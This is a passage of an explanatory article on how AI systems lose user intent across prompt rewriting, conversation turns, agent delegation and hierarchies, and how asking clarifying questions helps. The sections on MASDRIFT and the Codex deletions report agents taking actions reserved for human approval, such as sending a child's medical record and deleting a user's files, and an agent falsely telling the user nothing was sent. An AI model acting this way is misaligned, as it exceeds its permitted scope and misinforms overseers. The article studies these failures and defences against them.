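Unlike most studies of drift, this one had a known intent, since everyone could see the picture the participant was trying to make. That also makes it a hard test for a rewriter, because adding clouds might satisfy someone who wants a pleasant picture of a sunflower but not someone copying a photograph without clouds.

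Current systems still rewrite prompts, though users can sometimes see the result. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide says that a model such as GPT-5.5 automatically revises the prompt and returns the new version to the developer. In the guide's example, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revision puts the scarf on the otter, which is one reading of an ambiguous phrase, and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a rewriter that is on by default for several versions of Imagen 3 and 4. Developers can turn it off. When it is on, they receive the rewritten text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words.

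Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, used one language model to rewrite prompts for the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and another to check what share of each prompt's requirements the image met. Rewriting raised that share from 69.3% to 72.1% on prompts that needed only more detail, and from 37.7% to 50.8% on prompts whose content the model had to infer.

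The prompt "A cherry tree in winter" belongs to the second group. Given the original prompt, the image model drew spring blossoms. The rewrite fixed this by asking for bare branches and no blossoms. It also asked for light snow, a quiet landscape and possibly a grey sky. The reported gain is based on requirements the images met, so it doesn't show whether people wanted these additions.

Some added details come from how developers train and instruct the rewriter. *Prune to Expand* (Wu, Sun and Ma, 2026) describes a common method in which developers take a long image caption, shorten it to something a user might type, and train a model to restore the original. If the caption mentions a red bicycle and the short version doesn't, the model learns to supply details it couldn't have inferred. Wu and colleagues therefore remove redundant sentences from the captions before training. *A Comprehensive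 Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) instructs its rewriter to make short prompts "extremely detailed and descriptive".

Abdulrahman and colleagues mainly wanted to remove the separate rewriting step. They trained the image model's text-processing component to produce a similar effect directly from the short prompt. The trained model matched the rewriter on prompts that needed detail and recovered 41% of the rewriter's gain on prompts that needed inference, with almost no extra delay. But the additions no longer exist as text, so a user who wonders why the sky in an image is grey has no revised prompt to read.

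### When an addition is welcome

Some additions are as necessary as the login line in the tennis specification. The prompt about the cherry tree didn't mention bare branches, but a picture without them would be wrong. Human experts supply such details too. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026) summarises a study by Krishna and colleagues in which GPT-4 and CodeLlama wrote specifications about as complete and consistent as those of entry-level engineers. It also cites work in which models' revisions brought requirements closer to what stakeholders wanted.

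An addition is a choice the model made for the user, rather than an inference, if its opposite would also fit what the person wrote. When the prompt is "a cherry tree in winter", bare branches are an inference because a tree in blossom wouldn't fit, but a grey sky is a choice because a blue one would fit as well. By the same test, L1 (members log in) is an inference, while L4 (members pay by card) is a choice because a page that takes no payment would also fit the secretary's instruction.

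*Lens* (2026) also instructs its rewriter to add only "direct, necessary inference that is clearly implied by the user input", though it permits reasonable visual details that help make the picture concrete. If a prompt is already detailed enough, the rewriter should leave it almost unchanged. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) treats its rewriter as "a translator of intent rather than an enhancer of content", and sets the standard that rewriting should never do worse than leaving the prompt alone.

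Reversing an addition to see if the result contradicts the instruction works only with some background knowledge. A patient record without a date of birth doesn't contradict the words "new patient information", but anyone who has worked in a doctor's office would expect one and would be right to include it. The same knowledge causes problems when it overrides what the person wrote. *Maestro* (2025) reports that a language model sometimes judged a fantastical image prompt illogical and "fixed" it, producing something fundamentally different from what the user wanted.

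A choice can also be harmless. Every outdoor picture needs some kind of sky, and if the user would accept blue or grey, the model can pick either. A single picture only has to fall inside W, the set of outcomes the person wants, but a booking page has to allow every booking in W, which is why the one-hour limit in L2 does harm. Jahani and colleagues' participants wanted something very close to one particular image, so almost any added detail risked putting the result outside W.

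When a model can't tell whether a choice matters, it can mark the detail as undecided. Rahmanian and colleagues did not count it as an error when a model used a neutral placeholder, such as a note that a field's type was still to be decided. L4 could similarly have read "Payment: not specified", so that the secretary would see there was a decision to make and the club would not be committed to taking cards.

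## How intent is lost across conversation turns and hand-offs

Often one agent writes a specification, another divides it into tasks, and a third writes code from one of those tasks, perhaps without seeing the specification or the original instruction. A conversation is similar because the model's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one. Each step builds on the text before it, including any mistakes.

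Line L3 of the tennis specification wrongly required an administrator to approve every booking. A second agent reading that line would sensibly plan an approval screen, an email to the administrator, and a rule for requests that nobody answers within two days. A third agent that received only those tasks would have three consistent reasons to believe the club wants bookings approved.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of drift among 15 risks of multi-agent systems. It arises in sequential hand-offs, where later agents see only what earlier agents wrote. The paper also describes systems in which the agent that receives the request concentrates on dividing it into tasks and overlooks an ambiguity, so the agents below it get clear instructions based on only one reading of the request.

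### A simple model of repeated loss

Suppose that each step preserves a particular condition with probability 1 − e, and that no later step restores a condition once it has gone. After k steps:

P(condition lost) = 1 − (1 − e)^k

If e is 0.03, the chance of loss is about 14% after five steps and 26% after ten. The arithmetic is the same as for many gaps in one specification, but here a single condition faces the risk at every step.

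The formula applies the same loss rate to every condition, but some real conditions are more likely to be lost than others. Suppose a tenth of them have a 30% chance of disappearing at each step and the others never disappear. The average loss at the first step is still 3%, but the total loss after ten steps is just under 10%, because nearly all the conditions that can disappear have done so by then.

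*EAIR* (2026) studied how agents in company workflows passed on news of a sales deal. The first summary dropped the manager's expression of uncertainty in 137 of 146 cases, while the scope changed in at most 3.3% of cases at any step.

Some steps are also more likely to lose intent than others. In 41 of the 65 episodes in which the agents misreported the status of a decision, the error first appeared in the customer record, which accepts only four statuses and so has little room for qualifiers like "probably". If one of ten steps loses a condition 21% of the time and the other nine each lose it 1% of the time, the total loss is 28%, close to the 26% from ten equally risky steps. But a check at the riskiest step would prevent more of that loss than perfect checks at the other nine.

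Later steps can also correct earlier errors. Of the 96 *EAIR* episodes with signs of drift, 60 ended without the error reaching the customer. If each step loses a condition with probability e and restores a lost one with probability r, the chance that a condition is missing levels off at e / (e + r). With e at 0.03 and r at 0.1, that chance is 17% after ten steps and never rises above about 23%.

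An agent can repair a loss more easily if it can see the original. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents passed on knowledge they had worked out from evidence. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and that loss disappeared when each agent summarised the original record instead. Each summary is then less affected by what earlier ones left out.

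### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Most people meet this problem in conversation, when they start with a rough request and add details as they go. To measure it, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces that a user might send one at a time. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages.

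A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand. Another model then played the user. It revealed at most one piece per turn and chose whichever fitted the conversation, so a tested model that asked a good question could get it answered. The tasks also included writing code, database queries and summaries. Models received credit for their best answer at any point in the conversation.

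Across 15 models and six tasks, average performance was 39% lower when the instruction was split across several turns than when it came complete in one message. The rewording involved in splitting it explains little of this drop, because performance was 95.1% of its original level when all the pieces were listed in one message.

The models had mostly become less consistent. A model could often solve a problem given in pieces in one conversation and fail at the same problem in the next. Each model attempted every instruction ten times. The 90th-percentile scores fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points.

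Laban and colleagues attribute much of this to early assumptions. A model that gets only the first piece of an instruction tends to guess the rest and write a full answer, then build on that answer even when the user's later details contradict it. In the code and maths tasks, conversations scored an average of 30.9 when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. This comparison may exaggerate the effect. Conversations ended as soon as an answer was correct, so a correct first attempt would always count as late if the researchers measured its position against the turns that took place.

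Tests that repeated the user's information provide better evidence. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the pieces arrived separately, 76.6 when a final message restated all of them, and 90.9 when it was given the same pieces in a fresh conversation. The model had the full instruction in the last two cases, but in the long conversation it also had its own earlier attempts and a message that they were wrong. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation.

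The drop also depends on whether new information changes earlier work. Two models translated a document about as well when they received it a sentence at a time as when they received it whole, because they could translate each new sentence without redoing the others. With a booking page, if the secretary mentions doubles in the third message, the model may need to change the booking form, the calendar and the check for overlapping times.

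The users were simulated and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the 39% loss is a poor estimate for current systems. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) found a similar loss, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro keeping about 60% of their performance, but both models were also in the original study.

Training can remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) taught models to hold back mid-conversation and then answer at the end as if they had received the complete instruction at once. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. Developers may have made similar improvements to newer models, so it is unclear how much accuracy those models still lose.

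### Wrong details in delegated questions

In a conversation, the model still has the user's words, but an agent that receives a delegated task may have only another agent's version of them. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Delegation* with simple factual questions, such as the release years of five books, the ages of Nobel laureates or the growth rates of four economies.

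In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web for every item. In another, an *orchestrator*, which assigns work to other agents, had to send each item to an *executor*, a copy of the same model that could search the web but couldn't see the original question. In a third, the orchestrator could either delegate an item or answer from memory. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model on facts from before and after their training. The table shows average accuracy.

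| | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

On older facts, forced delegation did no harm on average. On newer ones, it lowered accuracy by nine points.

Intent was lost partly because orchestrators added details to the questions they passed on. These details came from learned defaults, which are useful for familiar titles but misleading for unfamiliar ones. When GPT-5 specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older titles under forced delegation, but 6% of the time for books published after its training. Asked about the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, it told the executor to find the release year of a song with the same name. The executor correctly replied 2015, so a checker that compared this answer with the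 delegated question would have passed it.

Another new novel, *The Calamity Club*, became a "film or short film" in the delegated question. The executor came across the right book three times in its search results but guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted the answer.

Single agents added details too, though less often. GPT-5 was also more accurate when it worked alone. It was right for 63% of the new books where it added the kind of work. Another advantage of a single agent is that it still has the user's question when the search results contradict its guess.

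Banning added details would also remove helpful ones. For example, the orchestrator supplied the author's name for an older book called *Sebring*, which helped the executor find the right book.

Drift in the questions explains only part of the nine-point gap. More than a third of the average gap comes from GPT-5 on the economic growth questions, where its accuracy fell from 0.89 when working alone to 0.35 under forced delegation. Those questions ask about countries, whose names are hard to mistake for something else. Information was also lost on the way back to the orchestrator. Some executors could not open the recommended web page and did not report this, so the orchestrator sent them to the same page again. Across all the datasets, when a website refused access, single agents still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation. Telling executors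 to report such failures raised GPT-5's accuracy on the growth questions to 0.44 but lowered that of gpt-oss from 0.73 to 0.64.

### Goals that survive and limits that fail

Losing the user's intent does more damage when an agent can send, pay or publish than when it gets a release year wrong. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user asks for some preparation and reserves certain actions for later approval. For example, agents may check vendor payments and draft a batch, but must not issue any payment before the user approves. The agents have the tools for both the preparation and the reserved actions, and nobody tries to trick them.

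The researchers compared a single agent, groups of peers, and hierarchies in which supervisors pass work to agents that use the tools. The figures below are averages over five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with a reserved action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peers | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Hierarchy, one level | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Hierarchy, two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
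| Hierarchy, three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

No model exceeded 1% when it worked alone. Hierarchies completed more of the permitted work, but adding the third level raised completion by only half a point and increased reserved actions by eight points.

In one run, a requirement for human review was lost between a supervisor agent and its workers. A school had asked for a child's immunisation record, and the user wanted a packet ready for a nurse to review before anything went to the school. The chief agent passed this on correctly to two supervisors, but the first sent its workers empty messages. One worker inferred the goal from its assigned subtask, wrote a plan that ended with "transmit to school", and sent the record. A second worker under the same supervisor sent it again. The agents in the other branch, which kept the review requirement, stopped at a draft. The chief agent then wrongly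 told the user that nothing had been sent.

Lost messages explain only part of the rise, however. A separate model judged whether the limit had weakened or disappeared before an agent acted, and it did not find this more often in deeper hierarchies. In three-level hierarchies using Qwen3.7 Plus, agents took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found a lost limit in 1.3%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 23.0% and 1.0%. The judge caught 83% of the losses that people identified in a test sample, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

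In most of those runs, then, the agents probably still had the limit in some form when they broke it. This can happen when a condition remains in the shared text but no longer works as a prerequisite for the next step, as *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes. For example, "The nurse will review the packet" mentions the review without requiring anyone to wait for it. Deep hierarchies also gave agents more chances to overstep, with about 50 to 90 tool calls per run, compared with 5 to 7 for a single agent.

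When the limit disappeared, it was usually at the first hand-off, where the judge placed 88% of the losses. The share was 72% in three-level hierarchies, still more than the simple model with equal steps would predict. This pattern depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, however, because systems it led produced three quarters of the losses. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the first hand-off accounted for only 53%.

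Sol also shows how a careful model can hide drift. When every agent ran on Sol, the limit weakened or disappeared in 44.7% of runs, but agents took a reserved action in just 0.6%. When the researchers kept Sol in charge and gave the other jobs to the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate of reserved actions across the hierarchies rose from 1.0% with Sol alone to 24.9%, well above the 9.4% for Nano alone. Sol tended to leave out limits it would have followed anyway, and Nano acted on the instructions it received.

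The figures for Sol are rough. Xu and colleagues state that every model attempted all 600 tasks, but Sol's token totals and percentages match a run of only 200. Even so, the difference between 1.0% and 24.9% is too large for the smaller sample to explain.

### The Codex file deletions

In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported a similar failure in real use. According to Xu and colleagues, a user asked Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. Other reports followed, including one of a lost production database.

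OpenAI confirmed that the model had deleted files without authorisation but called the rare cases good-faith mistakes, according to *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* (Jucan, 2026), a HotNews article relaying The Register. *Будьте осторожны* (24 Канал, 2026) adds that the deletions happened in full-access mode on macOS and Linux, and that OpenAI was preparing a fix and advising users to restrict the program's permissions.

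The agent had access to every file, but the request covered only one directory. The software did not enforce this narrower limit, so staying within it depended on the agents' understanding of the request.

The incident fits the pattern in *MASDRIFT* but doesn't confirm the cause, because either a supervisor omitting the directory's name or a subagent mistyping a path in a delete command could lead to the loss of the same files. *MASDRIFT* also contains no coding tasks.

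### Rereading the request or passing permissions down

Xu and colleagues tested two ways to keep agents within the user's limits. Both start with a separate agent that reads the original request and writes a rule for every tool. Each rule sets what the agents may use the tool for, and whether they may use it now, only after approval, or never.

In the first method, the system keeps these rules outside the hierarchy and checks every tool call against them, so a supervisor's message can't change them, even by omission. In the second method, each agent passes a copy of the rules to the next and may tighten them but not loosen them.

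The table gives percentages of tasks, averaged over all the arrangements with several agents.

| Models | Reserved actions: no defence | Rereading | Passing down | Completed: no defence | Rereading | Passing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 94.0 | 94.7 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 94.9 | 93.0 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 85.1 |
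| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 84.5 | 80.4 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Sol leading Nano | 12.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 89.7 | 57.9 |

Passing permissions down almost eliminated reserved actions, but it also stopped agents from doing what the user asked. With Qwen, it blocked more than half of the attempted calls that the task required. Supervisors could not predict which tools lower agents would need, so they removed too many, and agents further down could not restore them. In the terms of the tennis specification, the set of permitted behaviours can only shrink. If the first set of rules is sound, so is every later set, but it may exclude most of what the user wants.

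Rereading lost less of the required work but let more reserved actions through. Many of the remaining reserved actions went through because the researchers automatically approved every request when the rules required the user's confirmation. When they replayed the runs with every request refused, reserved actions fell to 0.1% or less for all the models. Completion fell by at most about one further point, except with Sol, where it fell by 5.8. A real user who read the requests would probably get results between these extremes, but would have to answer them.

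The method still relies on an agent to turn the request into rules. If that agent misreads the request, every later check repeats the mistake. The tasks in *MASDRIFT* also favoured the method because each stated its limits. The tennis secretary's instruction doesn't mention Tuesdays, so an agent that reread it before every action would still let members book the court while the school was using it.

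## Asking the person before writing

The tennis secretary knows that the school has the court on Tuesdays, so the obvious way to get that rule into the specification is to ask the secretary before writing. Requirements engineers call this *elicitation* and had compared ways of doing it long before language models existed.

### How requirements engineers ask

Zowghi and Coulin, in *Requirements Elicitation*, describe about twenty techniques for gathering requirements. In *introspection*, the technique closest to what a model does by default, the analyst writes down what they think users want. Zowghi and Coulin consider it effective only if the analyst knows the users' work extremely well, and otherwise treat it as a starting point.

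Interviews are the most common technique. In a *structured interview*, the analyst works through a prepared list of questions. Asking "When is the court closed to members?" would reveal that the school uses it on Tuesdays, but only if the analyst had put that question on the list. In an *open interview*, the person leads the conversation. The secretary might mention the school while describing a typical week, or might talk for half an hour about the Saturday rush and never mention the school. Open interviews suit a field the analyst doesn't know yet, and often serve as preparation for a structured interview.

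Other techniques give people something to do. In *card sorting*, they group cards that name things they deal with and explain the grouping. A secretary with cards for singles, doubles and coaching might sort them by how long each booking lasts, which would rule out the one-hour limit in L2. But an analyst who had never heard of the school would not write a card for it. In *thinking aloud*, also called protocol analysis, people describe each step of a task as they do it. The secretary could take a phone booking this way, using the club's paper diary. But people tend to leave out steps they repeat constantly, so the secretary might turn past Tuesday without mentioning it.

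A *scenario* is a short story about one use of the system, including what could go wrong. "A member tries to book four o'clock on Tuesday" would be enough to prompt a correction. A *prototype* is a rough version that people can look at or try. It helps when they can't picture the options, such as how many weeks ahead members may book, but they can get attached to it and resist alternatives. Zowghi and Coulin also warn that prototypes are often expensive, which is less of a problem now that a coding agent can produce one in minutes.

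### Which techniques work best

*Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the experiments comparing these techniques. It found that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. The analyst's experience didn't appear to matter, and the studies found no significant benefit from using intermediate representations, such as diagrams, during elicitation.

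In *Systematic Review and Aggregation of Empirical Studies on Elicitation Techniques*, Dieste and Juristo (2011) found 564 publications, of which 26 were usable. They drew 17 conclusions from the 30 studies of 43 techniques in those 26 publications. The two papers do not independently confirm each other, because Dieste, Lopez and Ramos, in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, treat them as reports of the same review.

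The underlying studies are weak. Researchers had rarely repeated an experiment, and many did not publish the averages and variances that a meta-analysis needs to pool results. The reviewers instead grouped similar techniques and counted how many studies had the same result, so they could not estimate how much better interviews are. Interviews still came out best when Dieste and colleagues added 13 more studies, but one new result was enough to overturn an earlier finding about session length. Several of the added publications came from marketing research or from work on expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's decisions), so they are weak evidence about software projects.

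The interview experiments have their own limits. In *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations*, Carrizo, Dieste and López examined five of these experiments. All five took place in laboratories, and the researchers acknowledged limitations that included role-playing, simple problems and participants chosen for convenience.

The advantage of using a structured interview can outweigh the advantage of experience. In *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and Tanniru with 30 people. Novices who used structured interviews did better than experienced analysts who used open ones. When both groups used open interviews, the experienced analysts were only about 9% better, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

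Aranda and colleagues ran 12 studies with 124 people. In unfamiliar fields, no kind of experience was related to how much an analyst correctly elicited. In familiar fields, years of interviewing helped, but years of professional work had a moderate negative effect. They also cite a study by Hadar and colleagues in which knowledge of the field generally improved the results, but some knowledgeable analysts did poorly because they were overconfident or short of time and skipped obvious questions.

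A model could easily make the same mistake, since it has plenty of information about booking systems and none about this club. It would take little effort to add a standing list of questions to its prompt: who else uses this, when is it unavailable, and what must never happen? Onagh and Nayebi's full template worked like a written structured interview, and it nearly halved the number of failed tests.

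### Questions that start from a misunderstanding

A list of questions can't include one that nobody has thought of. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, found that an analyst's moments of confusion were a source of such questions. Ferrari held 34 open interviews with people who described software they wanted, and the researchers collected 232 remarks that struck Ferrari as ambiguous.

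One interviewee, an art historian, wanted a program to help attribute paintings to artists. The historian knew that many of the relevant photographs existed only on paper but hadn't thought this worth mentioning. Ferrari assumed they were digital and asked whether they were in .jpg or .tiff format. The historian replied that there was no digital archive.

The question worked because it put a false assumption into words. A model could do the same by asking, "Should Tuesday bookings use the same hours as the rest of the week?" The secretary would answer that the school has the court on Tuesdays. Asking "Do you have any other requirements?" would be less likely to reveal this.

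Confusion can also show that a person has not settled what they want. A doctor asked for software that would reduce unnecessary referrals to dermatologists, then gave examples of patients whose general practitioner had prescribed the wrong drug. When Ferrari pointed out the inconsistency, the doctor hesitated for ten seconds and then changed the main goal to helping general practitioners recognise conditions that could be severe.

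Ferrari and colleagues judged that 91% of the ambiguous remarks from software engineers and 96% of those from experts in other fields led to something unstated or previously unknown. They warn against treating these figures as a rigorous result. They classified the remarks themselves while developing their theory, and one of them was the interviewer.

The count also excludes misunderstandings that nobody noticed. Ferrari and Gnesi later found in *Interview review* (2018) that reviewing interviews reveals many ambiguities the analyst missed at the time. Since models tend to choose a plausible reading and carry on, they may have to look for ambiguity deliberately, for example by writing several versions of a specification and asking the person about the points where they differ.

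### When a question is worth its cost

Every question takes up some of the person's time, so a model needs a rule for when to ask. A simple one is to ask if:

p × C > q

Here p is the probability that the model's best guess is wrong, C is the time lost to a wrong guess, and q is the time the person spends on the question. Suppose a wrong guess causes 60 minutes of rework, and the person needs two minutes to read and answer a question.

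| Confidence in the guess | Expected rework without asking | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 × 60 = 6 minutes | 2 minutes | Ask |
| 99% | 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 minutes | 2 minutes | Guess |

The break-even point is p = 2/60, or about 3.3%, so the model should ask whenever it is less than 96.7% confident. If the rework would take ten hours, that threshold rises to 99.7%.

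The same reasoning applies to "Clear out last season's bookings". If the model didn't ask, its better choice was to keep the records, with an expected loss of 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes. Asking takes only two minutes, so it is much the better option.

The rule fails if the model's confidence is wrong. Suppose it reports 99% confidence in guesses that are right only 90% of the time. It skips the two-minute question and causes an average of six minutes of rework, a net loss of four minutes per guess. If the guesses are right only half the time, the rework averages 30 minutes. Underconfidence wastes less time. A model that reports 90% confidence when it is right 99% of the time asks a two-minute question to save an average of 0.6 minutes of rework, a net loss of 1.4 minutes. With these figures, a developer who doubts a model's confidence should have it ask more often than the formula suggests.

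Such adjustments don't help when the model hasn't noticed a gap. If it never considers that the court might be closed on some days, it has no p for Tuesdays and nothing to compare with the inconvenience of a question. This is also why answers to the questions agents already asked would have prevented few broken constraints, as Huang and colleagues estimate in *AM-BENCH*.

The model can also write its guess down as an assumption, as some of the research agents tested by Wen and colleagues did. At 99% confidence, the expected rework is 36 seconds. If the secretary takes five seconds to read "Assumption: the court is open every day" and would catch a mistake half the time, the line saves 18 seconds of rework on average. A detail too minor to ask about may therefore still be worth writing down, as long as the list of assumptions is short enough that the secretary keeps reading it.

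### Which questions get useful answers

A question can also fail because the answer doesn't help or the person can't give one. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both problems using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests that show whether a fix works. They removed one to three kinds of information from each issue and gave 700 of the shortened versions to a coding agent. Its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full issues to 23.7% with the shortened ones.

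The researchers then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success. They used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. Information about the error, such as an error message, scored highest (0.183), followed by details of how to implement the fix (0.098). A description of the expected behaviour scored 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so this order is tentative.

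Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that people often leave out information that matters less. According to their text, expected behaviour was missing from 65% of the 112 most underspecified issues and error information from 33%. Their table reverses these figures. If the table is right, their argument fails, because the information people omit most is also the most useful.

The ranking may not apply to the start of a new project. An error message helps an agent find faulty code, but a club asking for its first booking page has no error messages to provide.

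To study which questions people could answer, the researchers had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano generate questions about the shortened issues. They counted a question as answerable if the answer was in the full issue but not in the shortened one. Answerable questions tended to be about something the person could see, copy or run. For example, a user can report which version of Python they have but probably not which version would be optimal. The tennis secretary couldn't say how the page should handle race conditions, but could say what should happen if two members pick the same time.

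Only 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable by this standard, so the calculation above also needs to include a, the chance of a useful answer. The model should ask when a × p × C > q. At 90% confidence, a question with a 37% chance of a useful answer saves an average of 0.37 × 6 = 2.2 minutes and takes two, so it is barely worth asking. Asking more questions didn't reliably help, because success levelled off while the share of answerable questions fell.

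### When to ask

An answer helps less if the agent has already built the wrong thing. To measure this, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied the missing information themselves in 84 underspecified tasks. They inserted a message from the user at a chosen point, saying, for example, that the output should have been CSV instead of JSON. They set the timing as a percentage of the number of actions the agent needed when it had full instructions.

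The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Input" means the data the agent should use.

| Missing information | Full instruction | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use tasks: goal | 80 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 40 |
| Tool-use tasks: input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 33 |
| Code repair: goal | 83 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 46 |
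| Code repair: input | 83 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Code repair: constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 70% it no longer helped. In code repair, information remained useful throughout.

According to the paper's summary, any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none, but the code repair results contradict this. The clearest support for the claim is the drop from 33% to 25% for missing input in tool-use tasks, or about two of 28 cases. Samples this small also explain why some scores are higher than those with the full instruction.

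Asking early is still safer, and the best time to ask is before the model writes the specification. The model should first read whatever the person has provided, since Gulati and colleagues point out that an agent that asks too early may ask for something it could have found out. If the secretary has attached the club's rules, the model should look there before asking about doubles.

Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions of simulated office work in which agents were left to decide whether to question the user. The agents asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude completed more tasks than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%), so asking more often didn't guarantee success, though the models also differ in other ways. Newer models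 have since replaced all three.

### Training models to ask

A test that rewarded only finding missing information would favour a model that asked about everything. HiL-Bench, which Gulati and colleagues describe, therefore penalises an agent both for asking unnecessary questions and for failing to ask when it needs help. *LHAW* (2026) reports how much success improves per question asked.

Training needs a similar balance. The most direct reward would be whether the finished program works, but that would require a full run of the coding agent for every set of questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues rewarded four properties of the questions instead:

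- The issue does not already contain the answers.
- The questions are specific to the issue and differ from one another.
- The full issue contains the answers.
- The questions concern the kinds of information that had contributed most to success.

The final reward was the average of the four scores. If a set of questions failed one check, it received no reward for that check or the later ones, so the model couldn't earn credit for answerability by asking for information already in the issue.

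The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, in this way and called the result CLARITI. They compared it with other models on 250 issues, using the same coding agent for the repairs each time.

| Source of the questions | Questions per issue | Answerable | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | – | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 34% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
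| Full issue, no questions needed | – | – | 41.6% |

CLARITI resolved three more issues than GPT-5, which is too few to count as a difference, but it asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered three quarters of the success lost to missing information.

In one issue, a user reported unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces came from "TeX glue", a detail of the typesetting program that the user was unlikely to know. In another issue, CLARITI asked no questions, and all of GPT-5's were unanswerable.

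Without the reward for answerable questions, the trained model solved only 24.4% of the issues. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's input. But 34% of the trained model's questions were answerable, and GPT-5 nano raised success to 29.6% with the same share. Something else, possibly chance, must explain part of the drop.

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge a question by its effect on the result. Their example is an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive would help the agent choose, while asking which airline they prefer would only reveal something about the user.

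During training, the system takes one point in a conversation and continues from it several times, sometimes asking a particular question first and sometimes not. Then:

value of the question = average result after asking − average result without asking

A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict this value. After training, it picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero. This applies the ask-or-guess rule, but with the probabilities and penalties combined into one learned number.

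The value of a question also depends on how the agent uses the answer, and that use changes as training improves the agent. The researchers therefore kept updating the controller. When they stopped updating it early, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On travel planning, it scored 63.7%, compared with 26.7% for the untrained model and 50.5% for the best alternative method. On IN3, which tests whether an agent asks about incomplete requests and proceeds with complete ones, it scored 84.0%, compared with 65.7% for the untrained model and 77.5% for the best alternative. Some other gains were tiny, such as 24.9% against 24.2% on telecom support.

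The agent sometimes answered correctly without having asked enough. On one set of requests with missing information, CLEAT answered 48.4% correctly but resolved every missing point in only 34.9%, so for at least 13.5% of the requests it reached the right answer with something still unresolved.

CLEAT also accounts for the user's time only if the benchmark includes a penalty for using it. Without one, the controller will take two minutes of the secretary's time for any predicted gain, however small. Training it on real conversations would also be difficult, because a person can't return to the same point in a conversation several times and respond each time as if it were the first.

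### What simulated users leave out

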